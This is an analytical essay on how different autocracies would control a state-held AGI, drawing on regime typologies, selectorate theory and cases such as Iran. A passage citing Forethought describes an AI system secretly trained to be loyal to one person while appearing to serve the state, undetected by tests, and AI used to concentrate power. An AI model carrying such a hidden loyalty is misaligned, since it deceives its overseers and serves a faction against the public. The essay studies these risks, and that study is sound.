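# How Personalist, Single-Party and Military Autocracies Would Differ in Controlling a State-Held AGI

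## What kinds of autocracy are there, and what would controlling an AGI involve?

An autocracy is a state whose rulers do not owe their power to reasonably fair, competitive elections. Political scientists sort autocracies by who can constrain the ruler, which may be a ruling party, the officer corps or nobody. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. An AGI is state-held when a government controls its computers, model and instructions, regardless of who built it. Political scientists have published little on whether the differences among autocracies would restrain or help a ruler who held such a system.

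Suppose three governments each had the same AGI, and each ruler wanted it to read his colleagues' private messages for signs of disloyalty. A general secretary would have to deal with a politburo, the top committee of a ruling party, whose members may have followings of their own. The head of a junta, a government of senior officers, would face commanders with troops. A lone ruler, who picked his colleagues and can dismiss them, might simply give the order. But he would not necessarily get his way most easily, because the politburo might never learn of the order, and the commanders might like having a machine that watches their subordinates. Comparing the three cases requires defining each kind of regime and explaining what controlling an AGI involves.

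### How Geddes and her colleagues classify regimes

The usual classification goes back to Barbara Geddes's *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), written to explain why dictatorships end in such different ways. Geddes argued that the kinds of authoritarian rule differ from each other as much as they differ from democracy, and she sorted 163 regimes in 94 countries by type. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule and has some say over policy. In a single-party regime, one party dominates office and policy, though others may legally exist. In a personalist regime, office and its rewards depend much more on the discretion of one leader. That leader may be a soldier and may have founded a party. Juan Perón founded one in Argentina, but Geddes counts his regime as personalist because he kept a near monopoly over policy and appointments.

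Fifteen years later, Geddes rebuilt the scheme with Wright and Frantz. Their *New Data Set*, the manuscript of the article *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It defines a regime by the basic rules, written or unwritten, that determine whose interests are represented in the leadership group and whether those people can constrain the dictator. The leadership group is the small set of people who make the most important decisions and whose support the ruler must keep. Its members other than the ruler are the insiders.

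To assign a type, Geddes and colleagues look at who controls policy, the selection of leaders and the security forces.

| Type | Who holds control | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-party (single-party) | A ruling party that can at least sometimes constrain the leader | Mexico under the PRI, Tanzania under the CCM |
| Military | Officers as an institution, able to constrain the officer in charge | Brazil 1964–1985, Argentina 1976–1983 |
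| Personalist | One person, civilian or soldier, with a narrow group around him | Uganda under Idi Amin, Libya under Qaddafi |
| Monarchy | A royal family | Iran before 1979 |

Geddes and colleagues call a regime "military" only if it is led by an officer whom other officers can constrain. They class a general whom other officers cannot constrain as a personalist ruler, even if the army put him in office. The difference is hard to observe from outside, so their coding combines several facts, including who controls the security apparatus and whether the ruler has had other officers killed or jailed. In Brazil, senior officers chose each president in turn after consulting a few civilians. Amin also came to power through a military intervention, but he then ruled alone, and most of the officer corps lost its political influence.

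José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Raymond Vreeland use a simpler rule and call a regime military if the dictator wears or has ever worn a uniform. Anyone can replicate that rule, while Geddes and colleagues admit that their own takes more judgement. But the simpler rule puts Amin and the Brazilian presidents in one category, which loses the distinction that matters most for controlling an AGI. A Brazilian president who turned an AGI on his fellow generals would have been attacking the people who chose presidents.

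A regime can drift far from its founders' intentions, as Chile's did. The officers who took power there in 1973 meant to rule as a group. According to Geddes, they accepted Augusto Pinochet as head of the junta because he was the most senior among them and seemed professional, respectful of rules and rather wooden, but they misjudged him. She places his regime in an intermediate category, with Suharto's in Indonesia, because the army kept some autonomy and influence under both men. Brazil's officers chose Humberto Castello Branco for much the same qualities, and he did resist gathering power for himself.

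Such hybrids are common enough to affect the statistics. In their article, Geddes and colleagues group hybrids of military and personalist rule with the military regimes, and party hybrids with the dominant-party ones. They also add two smaller categories to these groups. Oligarchies, where elections are competitive but most people cannot vote (as in South Africa before 1994), count as dominant-party regimes. Indirect military regimes, where elected politicians hold office while the army bars popular parties or dictates key policies, count as military ones. Because of the hybrids, the article's averages for "military regimes" include some rulers who had already partly escaped their fellow officers' control, so the difference between a collegial junta and a strongman may be larger than the averages suggest.

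Geddes's original scheme left out monarchies, while the later one gives them their own category. They fit awkwardly into a three-way comparison. The last Shah of Iran made the basic decisions with a few advisers he had chosen himself, which sounds personalist, but in other monarchies the ruling family can replace the monarch. For an AGI, it is sensible to ask the same questions about a royal family as about a politburo, namely whether its members can find out what the ruler is doing and whether they can stop him.

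Dominant-party regimes were the most common type of autocracy for most of the period after 1946, but they fell by about half at the end of the Cold War. Military regimes declined from the 1980s on. The share of personalist regimes rose throughout the period, and by 2010 they rivalled dominant-party regimes as the most common type. Judging by these trends, a military regime is the least likely of the three to hold an AGI when one arrives, though it could.

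### Types or degrees?

The main objection to classifying regimes this way is that a type is a fixed label, while a ruler's freedom from his colleagues varies by degree and can change within a few years. Geddes noted in 1999 that many officers who seize power go on to concentrate it in their own hands, hold plebiscites and found parties, and that some of them change the nature of the regime by doing so. She coded these changed regimes by their later and usually more stable period. The label therefore fits most of the regime's life but not the years when the ruler was still gaining independence from his colleagues, which are the years of most interest here.

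Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026), introducing a special issue of the journal *Democratization*, go further and argue that static labels hide important changes in how rulers exercise power. They want scholars to study personalisation separately from personalist rule. Personalisation is the process by which a ruler takes power from those who could constrain him, and personalist rule is only one possible outcome. The process can happen under any type of regime, including a democracy, and it can stop partway. In China, for example, a party still rules, but Xi Jinping has gathered power that earlier leaders shared.

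Richter, Llanos and colleagues (2025), in *Personnel Management, Institutional Engineering, and Coercion*, describe the process in observable terms. A chief executive tries to gain power at the expense of other political actors by expanding his own authority or reducing their oversight of him, either when policy is made or when officials carry it out. Russia fits this description, since CNAS's *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies* (2021) recounts how Vladimir Putin, after his election in 2000, removed the checks that the legislature, courts, regions and civil society placed on him and put loyalists in key positions.

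One reply to the objection is to measure the degree. The creators of the *Autocratic Regime Data Set* have extended it, for their book *How Dictatorships Work*, with characteristics that vary over time and an index of personalism. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, goes about it statistically. Nobody can observe a ruler's power over his colleagues directly, but one can record many signs of it and infer the underlying quantity, much as an examiner infers ability from a set of answers. A common form of such a model is

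P(sign *j* appears in country *i* in year *t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*<sub>j</sub>(*θ*<sub>it</sub> − *a*<sub>j</sub>)))

where *θ*<sub>it</sub> is the degree of personalism in that country and year, *a*<sub>j</sub> is the level at which the sign becomes more likely than not, and *b*<sub>j</sub> is how sharply the sign separates high levels from low. Some signs appear early in a ruler's rise and others only when he is close to supreme, and the model weighs them accordingly.

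Wright recovered three dimensions from dozens of recorded features, and they correspond to party dominance, military rule and personalism. This supports Geddes's original typology, since her three types reappear in data that could have produced other groupings. It also supports her critics, because a country can score on all three dimensions at once, and Wright finds that personalism changes from year to year in ways the existing typologies miss. Sumner and Gandhi (2020), in *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies*, offer a related measure. They start from the fact that dictators come to power with the support of elites who can also remove them, and that those who get through this dangerous period are likelier to survive. If they are right, it also matters when an AGI arrives, because a ruler in his second year would still have colleagues able to refuse him the system, while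 a ruler in his twentieth might not.

A regime's type identifies the body that could constrain the ruler, and its degree of personalisation indicates whether that body still can. Selectorate theory instead classifies governments by how many supporters a ruler needs and how large a pool he can draw them from. Geddes and colleagues object that a junta and a strongman could match on both measures and still differ in how much anyone can constrain the ruler.

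### Four powers over an AGI

No data set on political regimes has a measure of control over an AGI. How engineers build and run current AI systems suggests provisionally dividing this control into four powers. The same person or group need not hold all of them.

*Possession* means holding the computers and the model. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. Running it requires specialised chips. Whoever holds the building, the chips and the file can switch the system off, deny it to others or carry away a copy. Unlike older instruments of force, such as tanks, an AGI can be taken without depriving its holder of it. If an air force copied the weights of the army's AGI, the army would still have its AGI and the air force, given enough chips, would have one too.

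*Instruction* is the power to tell the system what to do, and includes the rules for whose instructions prevail when they conflict. The operators might set up the system to accept orders from a single account, or to accept only orders that two officials have approved. Giving instructions takes no technical skill, so a ruler may well mistake this power for complete control of the system.

Further *training* changes how the model responds to every later instruction, including perhaps what it refuses or whose authority it treats as final. The work needs specialists and computing time, and outsiders find the results hard to verify. A small team could in principle train a model to favour one man while leaving the committee's approval rules unchanged on paper.

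The last power is *inspection*, which means having access to records of what people asked of the system and what it did, and being able to test the model itself. A politburo member cannot object to an order he has never heard of, and a log is of little use to him if the ruler's office keeps it and can edit it.

Control of an AGI depends heavily on how these powers are combined. In a junta, for example, the army might guard the data centre while the president's staff write the instructions, a civilian laboratory does the training, and only the president's office sees the logs. Control is formally shared, but the army's only real leverage is the threat to cut the data centre's power, and the generals can use that threat sensibly only if they know there is something to object to. Access to the logs would greatly strengthen their position, even if the army's physical role stayed the same.

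Geddes and colleagues look past formal institutions to what a dictator has done, such as whether he has jailed officers. The same approach would work well for AGI control. A coder would look at the custodians, the people who run, train, secure and repair the system, and ask whether a committee or the ruler alone appoints them, whether he has dismissed or arrested any of them, and whether anyone who does not answer to him can read the logs. The answers would cover both routes to personal power that Richter and colleagues describe, since a ruler enlarges his authority by taking over instruction and training, and reduces oversight by closing the logs.

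### Four uses that someone might want to restrain

A colleague who would stop a ruler from using an AGI for one purpose may gladly help him with another. At least four uses need separate treatment:

- against the population, for surveillance, censorship or choosing whom to arrest;
- against insiders, to watch them, find plots among them or gather grounds for a purge;
- against other states, in cyberattacks, weapons design or the conduct of a war;
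- hasty deployment, which means giving the system important work before anyone has good evidence that it does what its operators intend.

Insiders have an obvious reason to resist the use of an AGI against themselves, but much less reason to resist its use on the public, since a popular uprising would threaten them along with the ruler. A party that can restrain its leader therefore won't necessarily rule everyone else more mildly. Geddes and colleagues compared their regime types with Polity scores, a common measure of how democratic a country's institutions are, and found that dominant-party regimes usually score lower than personalist and military ones.

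The uses are also hard to separate technically. A system that can search the messages of ten million citizens can search those of two hundred officials, perhaps with no more than a new instruction. Insiders who approve the domestic surveillance may therefore be building the tool for their own removal. Whether they notice in time depends largely on the power of inspection. Some experienced politicians would surely see the danger and demand safeguards from the start, but Pinochet's colleagues were experienced too, and they thought they had picked a safe man.

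Motives are more mixed for the other two uses. Insiders suffer along with the ruler if a war is lost, and they may share the gains if it is won. Hasty deployment can cause harm that nobody intends. A failure could hurt both the ruler and insiders, so they all have reason to be careful, but they may also hurry for fear that a foreign rival will get ahead.

### Which autocracies are near the frontier?

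By late 2026, the strongest AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They still do some kinds of work badly, and whether they already count as AGI depends on how much weight one gives to those weaknesses.

China is the clear case of an autocracy close to this frontier, though estimates of how close vary with the measure. The Associated Press, in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), reported in September that China was closing the gap with the United States. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that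 since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. This is a rough but usable guide to China's position, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public test data and by eight to ten months on those with private test data.

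The gap can look much wider on a single ability. In July the American and British government testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which assessed a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the model scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. These scores are from July, and later models may compare differently.

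None of this yet amounts to a state-held AGI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier developers in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, finds that state policy and capital are behind the models' spread abroad, and devotes an annex to the developer Zhipu and the Chinese army's cyber force. The committee is making a case for American countermeasures, and its report should be read as advocacy. But even by the committee's account, companies hold the models, and a Chinese government that wanted its own AGI would have to take over one developer or pool the work of several.

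Open weights also extend the question to more governments. Any state with enough chips can download such a model, instruct it, retrain it and keep the logs to itself. A personalist ruler or a junta therefore does not need to build a model, though the one it downloads will be some months behind the frontier. A government that rents a closed model from a foreign company has much less control. It can give the model instructions, but the company holds the weights, does the training and can end the service.

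None of the 280 regimes in the data of Geddes and colleagues had an AGI, so any comparison of how a politburo, a junta and a lone ruler would control one is an inference from evidence about coups, purges, wars and weapons programmes. Some of that evidence should carry over well, such as findings on how rulers behave when nobody dares bring them bad news. The inference is less reliable where insiders could restrain a ruler because he needed people to fight, police and administer for him, since an AGI might do part of that work.

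## What does selectorate theory predict if a ruler needs fewer supporters?

A ruler whose AGI did part of the work of soldiers, police and officials might need fewer people to keep him in power. This section assumes, without arguing for it, that an AGI could replace them. Selectorate theory tries to explain how the number of people a ruler depends on affects the way he governs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) and apply it to democracies, party states, juntas and monarchies.

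### Why supporters stay loyal

The theory describes any government by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition (W) is the members of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) presents a formal model based on these sizes. The ruler spends his revenue on public goods, such as national security, which benefit everyone, and on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which he gives only to his supporters. He keeps whatever is left.

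In one illustration of the theory, a ruler has $1,000, enough to provide a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country. If he needs ten supporters, he can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If he needs 100, he can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. A ruler who needs few supporters therefore tends to govern through favours.

A challenger may try to outbid the ruler for his supporters. But once in office, the challenger will want to surround himself with the people he gets on with best, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. In the model, someone who helps him to power has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in his coalition, while the current ruler's supporters already have theirs. If W is small relative to S, defecting is a bad gamble and the ruler can buy loyalty cheaply. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call this the loyalty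 norm, though it comes more from fear of exclusion than from custom.

Rulers should therefore want a small coalition and a large selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that universal suffrage with rigged elections gives them both, since few of the many people who could in principle join the coalition ever do. The ruler's supporters would rather have a small selectorate, because they can demand more from the ruler when few people could replace them.

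### Where the three regime types fall

A single-party regime has a large selectorate, which may include every party member, and a small winning coalition at the top. A junta also has a small winning coalition, but its selectorate includes only senior officers, so the ratio of coalition to selectorate (W/S) is much higher. In this respect a junta resembles a monarchy, whose selectorate may be a single family. Harvard Growth Lab's talk on the theory, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, gives the Saudi royal family as an example.

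The size of the selectorate is harder to infer from regime type in personalist regimes. A ruler who can promote and dismiss anyone he likes has a selectorate as large as a party's. But if he trusts only his clan or his old regiment, it may be as small as a junta's. The ruler himself may not know how widely he could safely look for replacements.

### A simplified version of the model

Leaving out public goods makes the model simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the ruler has revenue R each year, and his supporters value next year's income at a fraction d of this year's. A challenger can offer all of R to the W people he needs, which comes to R/W each. He will do this only once, because after taking power he will behave like any other ruler and pay each supporter the going rate, z. A defector therefore gets R/W now and, from next year on, has a W/S chance of receiving z every year. A supporter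 who stays gets z every year for certain, and he will stay if

z/(1 − d) ≥ R/W + (d/(1 − d)) × (W/S) × z

The smallest payment that satisfies this condition is

z = (R/W)(1 − d)/(1 − dW/S)

and the ruler's total bill for W supporters is

Wz = R(1 − d)/(1 − dW/S)

The table applies this formula to a junta and a ruling party, with R = 100 and d = 0.9. The sizes of W and S are only illustrative.

| Case | W | S | Total pay | Pay per supporter |
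|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junta without an AGI | 10 | 20 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Junta with an AGI, all 20 officers still eligible | 2 | 20 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Junta with an AGI, only four people with access to it count | 2 | 4 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| Ruling party without an AGI | 20 | 2,000 | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| Ruling party with an AGI, all 2,000 still eligible | 2 | 2,000 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Ruling party with an AGI, only four people with access to it count | 2 | 4 | 18.2 | 9.1 |

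If the AGI reduces the number of officers the junta's ruler needs from ten to two, the amount he must spend to keep their support falls from 18.2 to 11.0. But if only the four people with access to the AGI have a say in who rules, it returns to 18.2. Each of the two remaining supporters can then demand five times as much as each of the ten could, because each would have a one-in-two chance of a place in a challenger's coalition. In this version of the model, the size of the coalition (W) affects the ruler's spending only through its ratio to the number of people with a say (S). A ruler therefore gains from needing fewer supporters only if those he still needs are easy to replace.

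The ruling party's leader has much less to gain. His bill is already close to the minimum of R(1 − d), or 10, because so many party members could replace each supporter. Cutting his coalition to two saves him almost nothing, while concentrating power in four people with access to the AGI nearly doubles his bill. On these numbers, the head of a junta would gain the most from an AGI that replaces supporters, and a party leader would be hurt most if only a few people could operate it.

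The full model is more favorable to a ruler who shrinks his coalition. Members of a large coalition get much of their reward as public goods, which they would still enjoy under a challenger. They therefore lose less if the challenger excludes them, and the ruler has to spend more to keep their support. Members of a small coalition get nearly all their reward as private goods, which they would lose if excluded. A smaller selectorate, however, still increases what the ruler has to spend.

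### Who would be hard to replace?

In the four-person cases, the supporters the ruler needs would mostly be the AGI's custodians. According to the theory, the ruler would want many people to be able to do each custodian's job, while the custodians would want few. They might well come into conflict over routine matters, such as how many engineers to train, whether to write down procedures, and who holds the passwords. An AGI that could teach a new operator the job in a day would help the ruler, since almost anyone could then replace a custodian. Until an AGI can do that, the specialists who train the model further would probably be harder to replace than the people who type in instructions.

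Some safeguards could unexpectedly let a ruler stay in power with only one loyal official. Suppose the AGI accepts an order only if two particular officials both approve, and nobody else can take their place, so that W and S are both 2. The formula above no longer applies, because it requires W to be no more than about half of S. Above that level, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, the ruler only has to stop the challenger from assembling a winning coalition, not hold a whole one himself. Here he can do that by keeping one of the two officials loyal.

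With the same revenue and discount factor, that official would cost him 9.1, half the junta's bill. A two-person rule meant as a check on the ruler could therefore help keep him in office. However, the model assumes that the ruler survives a stalemate. A ruler who relied heavily on the AGI might not, because nobody could operate it.

### Would supporters accept a smaller coalition?

The junta in the table pays each of its ten supporters 1.8. If the AGI made eight of them unnecessary, the remaining two would get 5.5 each. An officer sure of keeping his place should therefore welcome the change, but one with a two-in-ten chance could expect only 1.1 on average and should oppose it. He would need about a one-in-three chance to do as well as he does now.

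Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, reach the same conclusion in a fuller model. Supporters who don't know whether a purge would remove them will usually oppose it, so a ruler has to carry it out before they can react. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who gathered Iraq's leading figures six days after becoming president in July 1979, announced that he had discovered a plot, and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters one by one. Guards escorted out those who were reluctant to leave, and the men still in the room cheered. The regime later executed 22 of the accused.

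An AGI could give supporters more warning than Saddam's colleagues had, because they might watch it take over their work. Suppose each of the junta's ten supporters believes he has a one-in-five chance every year of losing his place to the AGI, whoever is in power. He will then discount the future as if d were 0.72 instead of 0.9, and the junta's bill will rise from 18.2 to 43.8. An AGI could therefore make loyalty more expensive before making it cheaper. The ruler would also have a strong reason to hide how capable the system is, or to introduce it for a harmless-sounding purpose.

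If an AGI changed which people a ruler depends on, even a long-serving ruler might also face again some of the uncertainty of his first years in office. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone learns a new ruler's preferences at once, but they concede that in reality this takes years and that his coalition is shaky until then. They report that autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders on average, and that those who survive the first few years often last until old age or illness.

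### What if a challenger needs fewer supporters too?

The junta's bill falls only to 11.0 when its coalition shrinks to two, because the formula uses the same W for the ruler and his challenger. The challenger also needs only two supporters now, so he can offer them 50 each instead of the 10 each he could offer ten officers.

If the AGI helped only the current ruler, he could keep his supporters for much less. Suppose he needs two supporters, but a challenger must win over ten people to take power and inherits the AGI only afterwards. The challenger can then offer each of the ten at most 10. With S still at 20, the ruler can keep his two supporters for 1.1 each, or 2.2 in total, which is a fifth of what he pays when the challenger also needs only two.

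How a challenger could take power therefore depends on whether the AGI would obey whoever controlled the data centre or would keep obeying the ruler. If it would obey anyone with the right passwords, a challenger could target the few people who held them. But if the ruler had trained it to accept only his orders, a challenger would have to overcome it with troops and party officials. An insider with his own copy of the model and enough chips might need even fewer supporters than the ruler.

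### When the AGI replaces taxpayers and workers

The examples so far hold the ruler's revenue at 100, but an AGI might also change where his money comes from. If it doubled revenue to 200 and the junta's coalition stayed the same size, the ruler would pay his supporters a total of 36.4 and keep 163.6. His supporters would get richer too, because a challenger could also offer them twice as much. Insiders therefore have good reason to want a profitable AGI, even one that leaves most of the population without work.

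The population's position is much worse, and the nearest comparison is with oil. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith divide a government's revenue into taxes and what they call free resources, mainly income from oil, minerals and foreign aid, which it can collect with little effort from its citizens. In slightly altered notation,

revenue = F + N × t × f(g)

where F is free resources, N is the number of taxpayers, t is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each taxpayer produces when the government provides public goods g. Some of these goods are freedoms, such as free speech, a free press and the right to assemble. They make people more productive, but they also make it easier to organise a revolt. A ruler who lives on taxes loses money when he suppresses them, while one who lives on oil loses little. This is one account of the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have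 worse government.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the idea on data from 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. When governments with the smallest coalitions faced growing unrest, extra oil or aid income worth 10 per cent of GDP was associated with a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation in these public goods five years later. They found no significant effect where coalitions were large. In a second test, on 134 countries between 1962 and 1999, the same amount of oil income was associated with a drop in coalition size of only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

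The results fit the theory less well where unrest was declining. The theory predicts that free resources would make no difference there, because the ruler had no growing threat to suppress, but the estimated effect of oil on public goods was still significant and slightly larger. Oil income may harm public freedoms for reasons unrelated to fear of revolt. This is also a concern for AGI, because a ruler who had one might neglect the public even when it was quiet.

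Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks AI could make elites even less dependent on the public than oil does. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he argues that owners of capital have always depended on skilled people and workers, and that capable AI and humanoid robots would end this dependence. Production, innovation and military strength would no longer be tied to the size of a country's population. Elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as a worst case and focuses on the United States, leaving China to specialists. But the argument seems to apply at least as strongly to an autocracy, where the public can't vote the elite out.

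AGI income would differ from oil income in some ways. A ruler can sell oil abroad even if his own people are poor, but an AGI that served the home market would need customers with money. Carvalho warns that GDP could shrink dramatically if AI and robots replaced people, which might leave the ruler with less to hand out. The income would also depend on chips, electricity and custodians, any of which could give someone leverage over the ruler. An AGI that earned its money through exports, or directly produced what the ruler and his supporters wanted, would be more like an oil field.

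Free resources also make purges easier. A ruler who answers unrest by cutting public goods relies more on private rewards. His supporters then have more to gain if they survive a purge, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect them to resist it less. The theory also predicts that leaders who mainly fear a popular revolt widen their coalitions, while those who mainly fear a coup shrink them (summarised in Smith 2022). If an AGI made revolt much less likely, the ruler would mainly fear a coup, and the theory would predict a smaller coalition.

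### How well has the theory held up?

The evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than its mathematics might lead readers to expect. The 2003 book reported that larger coalitions were associated with better results on many measures, from economic growth to life expectancy. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) reran the statistics from the book's two core empirical chapters and found a serious mistake.

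Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so the tests had to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy in general. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tried to do this by replacing each country's democracy score with the part of the score that W and S could not predict. But this attributed any effect that coalition size shared with democracy to coalition size alone. Clarke and Stone proved that this method biases the estimate for W exactly as much as leaving democracy out.

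When the real democracy and income figures were put back in, 33 of the 70 published results either lost statistical significance or reversed direction. Larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending, although the theory had predicted higher spending. The book had also credited the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate.

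Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory*. They accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests without that method. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. These results support much of the claim that rulers with small coalitions provide fewer public goods, but they give less support to the loyalty norm, on which the worked example depends. In the book's data, W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99, so Clarke and Stone treated them as the same variable. Data like these can hardly show what happens when W falls and S doesn't.

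The original measure of W is also a poor guide to differences among autocracies. It gives a country up to four points, one of them for not having a military regime, so a civilian strongman can score higher than a junta whose members constrain their leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a better measure from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions. They compared it with eight common measures of regime type on 30 indicators of government policy, and it generally did better, even among non-democracies. This is the best evidence so far that coalition size matters within autocracies. However, it concerns the goods that governments provide and offers little evidence on whether a ruler can safely drop his supporters.

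Other critics doubt that the concepts suit autocracies at all. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson (2015) argue that it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the winning coalition in many autocracies, because no formal rules govern how one ruler replaces another or the rules don't matter. They also consider the measures of both groups flawed, which casts doubt on the book's findings about how long rulers survive. Finally, they think the theory's restrictive assumptions make the idea of a selectorate less useful than it was in earlier work.

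The lack of formal rules makes one-man rule especially hard to predict. A politburo has a membership list, but the number of people a personalist ruler needs may become clear only when some of them desert him. It might be easier to find out who has access to an AGI, since somebody must hold the passwords and guard the building, but this would not show how many of those people the ruler could lose and still stay in power.

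Researchers also disagree about whether a smaller coalition makes a ruler safer. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* argues, against selectorate theory, that insiders can counterbalance a dictator only when he shares power with a few of them, because larger groups find it hard to act together. If so, a ruler who used an AGI to cut his coalition from ten to two might save money but face two colleagues who could easily combine against him. The formula omits this risk because it assumes each supporter decides alone whether to accept payment for his loyalty.

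Geddes and colleagues agree that a dictator's need for support is central to understanding autocracies, but they think the interests of the people around him matter more than their number. They count it as a regime change when a coup replaces a junta dominated by one ethnic group with a junta dominated by another, even if both juntas are the same size. The same reasoning applies to a ruler's officers when the state holds an AGI. Under the formula, a ruler would pay the same for the support of ten infantry commanders as for that of ten signals officers, but the infantry commanders might see the AGI as a threat to their jobs, while the signals officers might expect to run it.

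## Could an AGI replace the soldiers, police and officials a ruler depends on?

A dictator who wants to break up a protest needs police officers who will do it, and soldiers in case the police refuse. He also needs censors, tax collectors and clerks. Any of them may do the job badly, leak his plans or change sides. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a company that builds some of the most capable AI models, argues that this dependence limits how repressive autocracies can be, because people are often unwilling to be as inhumane as their orders require. He believes that autocracies with powerful AI would escape this limit.

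He imagines armed drones that could do the work of soldiers and follow every citizen around. A system that read all electronic communications could list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that even dictators rely on other people today, which naturally spreads power through society. It describes three ways advanced AI could concentrate that power. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone who controlled a system's development could make it secretly loyal to him while it appeared to serve the state, and tests might not reveal this. Or a few people could keep the most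 capable system to themselves, gaining abilities in planning, weapons design and hacking that nobody else had.

An autocrat would clearly benefit from an AGI loyal to him alone and from denying his colleagues access to it. But a hidden loyalty would favour whoever trained the system, who might be an engineer working for a rival. Forethought considers the danger in every political system but designs its safeguards, such as oversight by the legislature, for democracies.

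### How many people would an AGI have to replace?

Rulers have a strong motive to replace soldiers in particular. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A ruler might not need to replace the whole army to be safe from it. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening, and a small robot force might protect a ruler in the same way.

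Such a force might not be very expensive. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run today and could cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers. Running 5,000 robots day and night would cost about $790 million a year at $18 an hour and about $44 million at $1, not counting weapons. The technology is the bigger obstacle, since Forethought concedes that robots must improve significantly before they can match people at all tasks.

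An AGI would probably take over desk work first. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes Chinese city police who increasingly work in command centres, monitoring data filtered by AI. Language models are now also taking over the officers' job of using these data to direct police units.

Other governments have announced bigger plans. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026) reports in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that Russia's digital development minister thinks AI could replace half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has said that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. These statements are weak evidence of what AI can do, but they show that some autocracies want to replace officials and say so publicly.

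An AGI without capable robots would replace analysts, censors and clerks well before riot police. This order could affect regime types differently, since a ruling party governs largely through officials, while a junta depends on its troops.

### Seeing people and stopping them

Until robots can do police work, a government that knows who its opponents are still has to send someone to arrest them. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented surveillance powers, but that they still rely on coercion by henchmen who can shirk, defect or disobey.

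Iran is the most recent large test of whether AI can replace the people who enforce a ruler's orders. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) attributes the regime's survival to extreme violence. The regime used live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

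Anastasopoulos and Lian use the case in an argument about errors of prediction, but it seems to be better evidence for Lian's point about enforcement. Detecting uncovered hair on camera requires no prediction, and the state could identify many of the women but still not make them obey.

Iran also weakens the hope that human enforcers will refuse, because enough of them carried out the killing. The regime may have brought in foreign militias because it didn't trust its own men or had too few of them, and capable robots would have solved either problem.

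Surveillance can also reduce the need for force by deterring protests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) describes a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* that linked public safety agencies' adoption of surveillance technology to fewer protests. An economist at MIT told the magazine that autocracies might look less violent because they would be better able to prevent unrest.

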